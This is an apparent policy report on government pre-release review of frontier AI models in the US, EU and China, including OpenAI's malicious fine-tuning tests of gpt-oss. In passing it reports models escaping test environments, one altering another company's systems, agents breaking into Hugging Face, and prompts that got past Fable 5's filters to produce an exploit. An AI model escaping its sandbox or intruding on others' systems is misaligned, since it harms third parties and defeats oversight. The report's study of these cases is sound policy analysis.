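Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong filters against misuse and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter suspending access for all foreign nationals, including those on its staff. The letter led the company to switch both models off.

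A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so most of what outsiders know about the reasons for the letter comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence that the filters could be bypassed.

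Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit.

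If those results are right, the order was a false hold, because it took away a model over something people could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a stake in the result, and outsiders cannot tell what else officials knew. The company also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old filters and their replacements and found them extremely strong. If so, one part of the department had praised safeguards that another part had judged inadequate.

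Anthropic says that American and British officials joined private testers in attacking Fable 5's filters for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. But another company made the finding that caused the withdrawal. The US government acted three days after release, which would have been too late if the weights had been public.

The remedy would not have worked for open weights either. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more innocent coding work. Anyone running downloaded weights could leave the filter out. Anthropic argued that if suspending a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, it would stop almost all new releases by frontier companies. The same standard would stop every capable open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals altogether.

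On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people and no longer required a licence. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it would proactively look for security risks and deal with them.

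### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios's source said that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, reportedly wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

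OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June and gave the government the partners' names. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including network defenders. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own, which put it below the "critical" level in the company's safety policy.

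CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official denied this, saying that companies decided for themselves when to release models and that no permission was "required or granted".

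### How long the delays were

| Model and users | Access limited | Access widened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, general public | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, some American organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6, general public | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |

The figure for GPT-5.6 is a fair measure of what the public lost, because Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch for the day the preview began. He had correctly told staff to expect a wait of a couple of weeks.

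None of these delays reached 30 days, but that doesn't show that a review can be completed in 30 days, because officials had seen both companies' models before the delays began. Anthropic's outside testing ran for several weeks before launch. According to Axios's source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the order against Anthropic. If a treaty deadline ran from the day a developer submitted its candidate model, that earlier work would have to fit within it.

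The two companies also got unusual attention, as a cabinet secretary dealt with each case personally. Both could spare staff to help the testers, but a small laboratory that publishes its weights for free could not easily send engineers to another country for two weeks. A review body that depended on such help would therefore be slower for the developers with the least money.

### The secret framework

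The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were reviewing a draft by late July, and that GPT-5.6 was released to the public weeks before the framework was finished. On 4 August officials briefed the industry on the finished text. They did not plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

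In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting described even those companies as relying largely on memory. It also found that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models caused before release. This gap was conspicuous after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the exemption for open-weight models on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings said that the framework covered only models that were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, and that it did not clearly define "state of the art". The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the administration seems to have added the distinction while writing the framework.

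Under this definition, every model is closed before publication, since only its developer has the weights. An exemption for open models must therefore depend on the developer's plans. A company might avoid review by announcing that it will publish the weights, then change its mind or keep postponing. The framework may address this, but nobody outside the process can check.

### Whether the system is voluntary

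The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration has built a licensing system without admitting it. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the government decided what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. It adds that the export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. OpenAI held back its launch two weeks after those controls were imposed.

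The administration's answer is that the order's text requires nothing from developers and that, as the White House official said, release decisions belong to the companies. The White House had earlier denied overseeing AI models at all, saying that oversight would chill free speech and innovation, according to King & Spalding. OpenAI also called its preview voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's treatment, according to Fortune (2026).

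Some evidence counts against the think tank's account of OpenAI's motives. If the company was already cooperating before 12 June, fear of the export controls cannot be the whole explanation. It is also unknown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But the think tank's main point doesn't depend on motives. Commerce showed that it could take a model off the market within three days of launch, with an unpublished letter and no hearing beforehand. After that, any request from the White House carries an implied threat. After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, although it said that some of this continued existing work. Levi and colleagues also mention milder pressures, such as the risk that a company that stays out may be worse placed to win government contracts.

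The order describes testing without giving the government power to block releases, but in practice the largest companies faced something close to a requirement for government clearance. For them this may be worse than an explicit licensing law, which would at least include published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

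The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a statute that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The same protections would apply to restrictions on open-weight models. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that secrecy leaves room for abuse. It gives the example of a president who allows one political party's committee, but not the other's, early access to a model before an election.

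Several bills existed by the summer. H.R. 6356, listed by the Congressional Research Service, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan (2026) that the work belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would also be a better partner for an international body than the NSA, which could share little with foreigners about how it tests a model for hacking ability.

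### Why open-weight models were left out

The White House has not published the framework or its reasons. Commentators have suggested several, the simplest being that a voluntary scheme cannot reach Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that the scheme was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3. American companies participate partly to stay on good terms with the government, which a laboratory in Beijing has little reason to care about.

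Industry pressure was another reason. Officials had hinted at restrictions on Chinese open models, which they alleged were trained on the outputs of American closed models, a practice called distillation. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned to defend open models, and the organisations behind the July letter also opposed premature limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to Axios that the administration feared the dominance of a few closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

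The absence of Chinese developers explains why the framework would do little about Kimi K3, but it does not justify exempting an American company that publishes weights and would have come if invited. The worry about domination by closed companies, like most arguments for openness, is a much weaker objection to a quick test with no veto, which is all the order offers on paper. Open-weight developers may not have believed the test would stay that limited, and after June they had reason to doubt it.

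Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that they should still be reviewed. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from testing for that reason. He adds that, according to security researchers, Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

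One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. A good reply is that reviewers can test the model without its safeguards, so easy removal is a reason for a stricter test. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This comparison is weaker than he suggests, because distillation produces a second model and leaves the first one's safeguards in place, and a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch what customers do with it.

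Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a published file. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law applies to those companies. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary firms would avoid it. This argument seems right for very large models but much weaker for a model that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy also compares weights with guns, which many countries have banned with some success, but guns are much harder to copy.

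Some critics also cite competition, arguing that the exemption helps the wrong companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source developers. If review delays a closed American model by two weeks but does not delay an open Chinese one, the Chinese model gains a little time with every release. An open American model would gain the same advantage, which may be part of the exemption's appeal to companies like Meta.

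The administration has kept other options. Axios reports that it had considered letting American firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios also reports that Commerce had weighed putting developers on its Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American trade unless they get a licence. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once they are released, so any such measure would have to come from outside it. These measures would apply to models already in circulation, limiting their use in the United States without affecting anyone's decision to publish.

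The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026), officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models.

### What a treaty would ask of Washington

A treaty like the one described at the start would require the United States to submit American open-weight models to an international body and perhaps wait for its consent. In the summer of 2026, the government declined to request even voluntary domestic review of such models. Its order disclaims any new power to license releases, and at the United Nations in September, Trump rejected international AI verification.

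A treaty that included China would remove one of the reasons for the exemption. It could cover Moonshot and Alibaba, which a voluntary American scheme cannot, so American developers would not be the only ones waiting. The free-speech objections would remain, as would the fear of domination by a few closed companies, though short deadlines and no fees for small developers might ease that fear.

The American arrangements would also need practical changes. An international body could not use a classified NSA benchmark unless the United States released it, so it would have to write its own hacking tests or accept an American summary. Most of its staff would be foreign nationals, whom the June letter cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Unless the inspectors had a standing exemption from export controls, the Commerce Department could cut off their access to a model halfway through a review. The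 rules would also have to be in writing, since member states could hardly ratify rules they had only heard in a meeting.

MacCarthy wants the United States to require the same safety protocols of every model sold or offered there, open or closed, American or foreign, and to use this condition on market access as leverage in talks with China. He argues that the administration's exemption for open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate. American negotiators would find it hard to insist that Moonshot submit its next model for testing if Meta could publish its own without testing.

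## Filing models with regulators in the European Union and China

Large developers already have to tell regulators in the European Union and China about their models. The EU has the closest thing to a working multi-state regulator, an office in Brussels that supervises the most powerful models on behalf of 27 countries but does not approve releases. China's internet regulator approves chatbots before the public can use them, but it mostly tests their answers, and its rules cover services rather than weights. Since October 2026, Chinese developers have also had to register some exports of model technology with the commerce ministry, and at least two have registered open releases.

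### When a developer must notify Brussels

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission told developers to estimate total training compute before a large training run begins, so the Commission should often hear about a model months before there is anything to test. According to the Act's preamble, early notice matters especially for models that will be open-source, because it may be harder to make a developer comply after the release.

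A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. This power matters for open-weight models because several strong ones fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 58% of that amount of compute and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 42%. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but only a fifth of the compute that would require a licence under China's draft export rules.

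The criteria for designation include a model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Having 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as evidence of high impact. This user count works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because people who download weights from a public site don't have to register with the developer. For an open-weight model below the training-compute threshold, the Commission would have to rely mainly on benchmark results.

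### Why the open-source exemption ends at the line

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, so some open-weight developers get no exemption.

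The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork because publishing a model makes it easier for others to see how it works. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, because publishing a model doesn't make it less dangerous. All developers of models with systemic risk must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

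The duty to prevent theft of a model's weights makes little sense after they are published. The Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet these duties, therefore requires security measures only until the developer publishes or deletes the weights. It also waives them for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The American rule of January 2025 similarly exempted closed models from licensing if they were less capable than an open one.

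The Commission also had to decide when someone who modifies an open model becomes responsible for it. Its guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, the same fraction that the American rule produced for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. A company fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 could therefore use about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it counted as the provider of a new model. People who remove a model's refusals use far less, so the Act's model rules would hardly ever apply to them, and the original developer has to anticipate what they will do.

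### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included no large Chinese developer.

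The safety chapter requires two main documents. The first is a framework that sets out how the company will judge risk and what level of risk it will accept. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

The second document is a report on the particular model, its evaluation results and its protections, and it explains why the company thinks the risk is acceptable. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers asked and how the model answered. Five examples may show that a test was badly designed, but outsiders would need the complete logs to judge how hard the company tried.

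Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Testers must try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. For an open-weight model, this should include fine-tuning. The Code suggests at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

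The main weakness for open releases is the deadline for the model report. Suppose a developer realises on 1 March that its next model will use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March and settle its framework by 12 April. It finishes the model in June and publishes the weights on 15 July. The report is normally due by the day of release, but the AI Office can accept a shorter interim version and allow 15 more business days, until 5 August, for the rest. By then, people could have been downloading the model for three weeks. Even a full report submitted by the normal deadline might arrive on the morning of the release, leaving officials no time to read it before the weights are public.

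### What the Commission can do after a release

The EU AI Act contains no waiting period, so a developer that has notified the Commission can publish its model at any time, and any enforcement comes afterwards. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

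The Commission would usually begin by asking for documents. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand the source code and access to the model through the developer's servers or other technical means. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover is above €500 million.

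It is doubtful whether the Commission could use these powers to inspect a model before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exemption protects an unreleased model from compulsory evaluation, even though the developer must notify the Commission about the model. After an open release, the Commission needs no permission because its testers can download the weights like anyone else.

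By that stage, an order to withdraw the model would have limited effect. The developer could take down its download page and stop offering the model through its servers, which would cut off people who rely on hosted access. European companies would probably hesitate to build products on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. But hackers could still get the weights from another site.

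Enforcement may still influence what developers do before they publish. A company that expects to sell its next model in Europe has reason to test the current one properly, and a large fine would make other companies more careful. This deterrent works best on rich companies with European customers. A small foreign laboratory that gives away its weights may have little money in Europe for the Commission to collect. However, foreign developers of models with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

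A developer can also try to exclude the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withheld rights to its multimodal models from companies based there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market takes on the provider's duties. This keeps someone responsible for the model, but it may leave a small software firm having to evaluate a model it didn't train.

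### China's tests of chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover most general chatbots. If a product only calls a model that another company has already filed, its provider can usually complete a simpler registration.

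The applicant assesses its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials check the documents, try out the service and pass the case to Beijing. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets an unusually definite pass mark. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 for a test, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. A national standard with much the same approach took effect in November 2025.

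The questions cover 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The 2024 document also tells developers to pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves. But it sets no test for these dangers, and the existing pass mark would not work for them because it allows 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for rude or misleading answers, but even one working recipe for a pathogen would be unacceptable.

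The limit on unnecessary refusals is more useful because it stops a developer from passing by making a model refuse every difficult request. An international reviewer could borrow the idea for closed models, and might also measure how often it holds back harmless models.

The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025, and more than 600 by November 2025. At least 250 services completed it in the last seven months of that period, which shows that a government can process many applications when provincial offices share the work. But many of the services are narrow products for a single industry, so the numbers are little help in estimating how quickly anyone could test a frontier model for hacking ability.

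Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2024 document sets a deadline for the assessment, and practitioners commonly tell clients to expect several months. A separate filing about a company's algorithms has a limit of 30 working days once the documents are complete, so a chatbot's launch date depends mainly on the assessment.

Publishing weights alone does not appear to trigger the filing. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. A Chinese laboratory could therefore put its weights on a foreign website without filing if it ran no chatbot in China, but most leading Chinese developers do run one. The 2024 document also required any Chinese company that built a public service on another developer's model to choose a filed one, so an open-weight developer that wanted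 Chinese customers had a commercial reason to file. These rules would not apply to a foreign user who downloaded the weights.

### Registering an open release with the commerce ministry

China's draft export rules of October 2026 would fill part of this gap by having the commerce ministry deal with weights sent abroad, while the internet regulator examines services offered in China. The ministry has said that installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own cloud servers there could qualify for automatic licensing.

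At first it was unclear whether the interim registration duty covered open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October, a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. So at least in practice, some open releases go through registration. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal also gives licensing model weights to foreigners as an example of what companies must register.

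Both companies finished within six days of the announcement, much faster than the other procedures in this field. But the account had an obvious interest in showing that the new system worked smoothly, and there is no sign that officials tested either model. According to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model had passed the draft's threshold of two trillion parameters by then. DeepSeek may have registered because of the vaguer top-ten test, or to be safe.

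According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the export list included an interim registration system, and the system gives the ministry data for deciding what to license later. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned on 20 November that the technologies covered and the activities companies must register were still unsettled. The law firm also lists AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the technologies that would need a licence once they meet certain benchmarks.

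If the ministry stopped granting licences for open releases automatically, the ordinary procedure for technology exports would presumably apply. It gives officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to issue the licence after seeing the contract. The total is about nine weeks, excluding holidays. An open release has no contract with a particular buyer, so the ministry would have to adapt the second step.

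More models will probably come under these rules. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Alibaba had announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times the threshold. The ministry promised in its published answers to journalists to remove technologies from the list as they became outdated. A movable threshold would also suit a treaty, because a model that looks exceptional this year may be ordinary next year.

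### Signs of tighter control

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) that the Chinese government might not keep supporting open-weight models. The evidence since mid-2026 is mixed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report from July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Xi Jinping encouraged open source without conditions that same month, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The article also reported that the planning ministry had tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that China's standards body had begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

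The draft standards could become binding in practice. China's 2024 requirements for chatbots were also a technical document from a standards committee, and they became the test used in practice for a compulsory filing. The same could happen with a standard on open releases if the commerce ministry made compliance a condition of automatic licensing, though there is no public sign yet that it plans to.

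Specialists disagreed about where the policy was heading even before the October draft. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted that officials would let developers release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. It said the government would be reluctant to go further because open weights help make up for a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that observers had been predicting since January 2025 that China would force developers to close their models, but developers had kept releasing open ones.

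The October draft fits the prediction of tiers fairly well, except that it calls for a registration form instead of a security review for frontier models. The October CNAS paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift in China's attitude. That description seems reasonable if "potential" is emphasized, since the ministry also promised to make open releases easy.

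Developers have become more cautious before the rules are final. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, before the draft appeared, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

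The draft is a plausible cause of the later changes, since it would ban the export of some AI tools for cyberattack. But companies may have had other reasons. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. Ding and Anderson also report that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any open-weight developer. It also matters how the companies reduced hacking ability, because downloaders can reverse the change if the companies only trained the models to refuse, rather than filtering the training data.

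Z.ai's warnings before release are the more promising practice for a review body to copy. While the weights were still private, the warnings gave defenders some of the benefit of the partner stage in the American order.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also has a new international body that might seem suited to release reviews. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among the founders.

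China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It has no known role in testing models and no known power to delay a release. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, so its members could in principle expand its role.

WAICO's early purpose seems to be spreading AI rather than checking it. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that it would ease technology exports between members when they served training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. This could become leverage because, as Homeland Security News Wire remarks, an institution that spreads a resource can also ration it. If China restricted open releases but gave WAICO members access to the weights, the organisation would begin to resemble a group of approved recipients.

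Countries whose companies compete with Chinese ones need to trust a review body, and WAICO would have trouble earning that trust because it is based in Shanghai and does not include the United States. It might still be useful to such a body. Many WAICO members have no laboratory able to test a frontier model, and they could use the organisation to press for a say in how the body reviews the open models they depend on.

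### What a review body could take over

| | EU AI Act | China's chatbot filing | China's draft export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | A public service in mainland China that could influence opinion | Sending core technology abroad, if the model passes any one of three thresholds |
| Who tests | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission may test later | The developer, then officials | Nobody so far |
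| What stays secret | Most of the model report | Most of the file, though the regulator lists filed services | The registration details |
| Time limit | Two weeks to notify; no waiting period | No fixed limit; several months in practice | Six days or less for two early registrations; about nine weeks for an ordinary licence |
| Power to refuse | Only after release | Yes, but over the service and not the weights | Possible under a licence, though open releases would get one automatically |

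The EU's early notice would be the easiest part to adopt. The two-week notice period starts when a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold, which gives testers time to prepare while training continues. Under a treaty, developers could be asked to send the same notice to the review body and the Commission. The treaty should also include a power like the Commission's to designate models below the threshold.

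The report that the Code requires is a good starting point for a common filing. The filing would need to include file hashes, complete evaluation logs and results after fine-tuning. Chinese developers that want to sell large models in Europe have to assess the same risks anyway, so one filing accepted by both EU and Chinese regulators would save them work. The two sides would first have to agree to leave out content tests based on core socialist values.

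Confidentiality rules could prevent regulators from sharing existing files. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under a suitable agreement, but the article does not mention international organisations. The treaty would have to expressly authorise the transfer, or developers would have to submit the files themselves. China would need a similar provision, especially for models trained on data that its laws treat as sensitive.

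To make the European system a real review, the EU would mainly need to add a waiting period. Developers of open-weight models would submit the full report, say, 30 days before publication, with no extension for late sections, and the AI Office would have a clear right to test the model during that time. This would not require a general licensing system if the AI Office had to justify any further delay in court. The Commission would also need enough testers to examine models within the 30 days, since otherwise the wait would only delay their release.

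## How open-weight models have been tested

A waiting period before release helps only if testers know how to examine a model that anyone will be able to modify. OpenAI tried to do this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and published a detailed account. Most other developers have done much less, and governments have mostly tested open-weight models after release.

### Why OpenAI attacked its own model

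Before gpt-oss, developers tended to estimate how much harm an open-weight model could do by reporting how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, so that it no longer refused requests. It gave one version extra training in biology and another extra training in hacking, and kept the modified versions private. The researchers call this method malicious fine-tuning.

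The extra training matters because a model without refusals may still be bad at the task. MacCarthy recounts that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed, how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but that does not show the answer would work in a laboratory.

In its tests, OpenAI imitated an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, $1 million buys 400,000 hours, about a fifth of the 2.1 million hours it took to train gpt-oss-120b. Those 400,000 hours provide roughly 70 times the 10²² FLOP of further training that the MIRI drafts would let anyone do without a report.

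Because OpenAI could not fix problems after the release, it gave extra weight to what gpt-oss would add beyond the models already available. It compared gpt-oss's results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

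### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper by Wallace and colleagues compare the models with human experts on five biology tests:

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on planning and producing a biological threat | About 20% | The fine-tuned version beat the experts; the released version scored about zero because it refused |
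| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | All models fell between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (a stricter baseline) | All models scored below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored lower |

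The models had a lot of biology knowledge but were worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI considered that weakness very important, since a novice is likely to make mistakes and need help finding them.

The fine-tuned model scored below o3 in most of the tests. The exception was the test of practical know-how, where Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead. The model card shows o3 ahead on the same test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. Wallace and colleagues used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so the figures are not exactly comparable. A regulator that refused any model scoring above o3 on this test could have reached opposite decisions depending on which document it used, so a usable threshold would need a margin for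 error.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran its own tests. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

The extra training improved the model's hacking ability much less. OpenAI tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks, and no model completed an attack on any of them unaided. According to the model card, no model succeeded even with hints, but the paper reports some success with them.

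Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long commands would take, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues argue that more hacking practice could not easily fix these weaknesses, because the model had already received a lot of general training in such skills. But someone who downloaded the model might fix some of them with better supporting software, so the low scores are weaker evidence of the model's limits than they seem.

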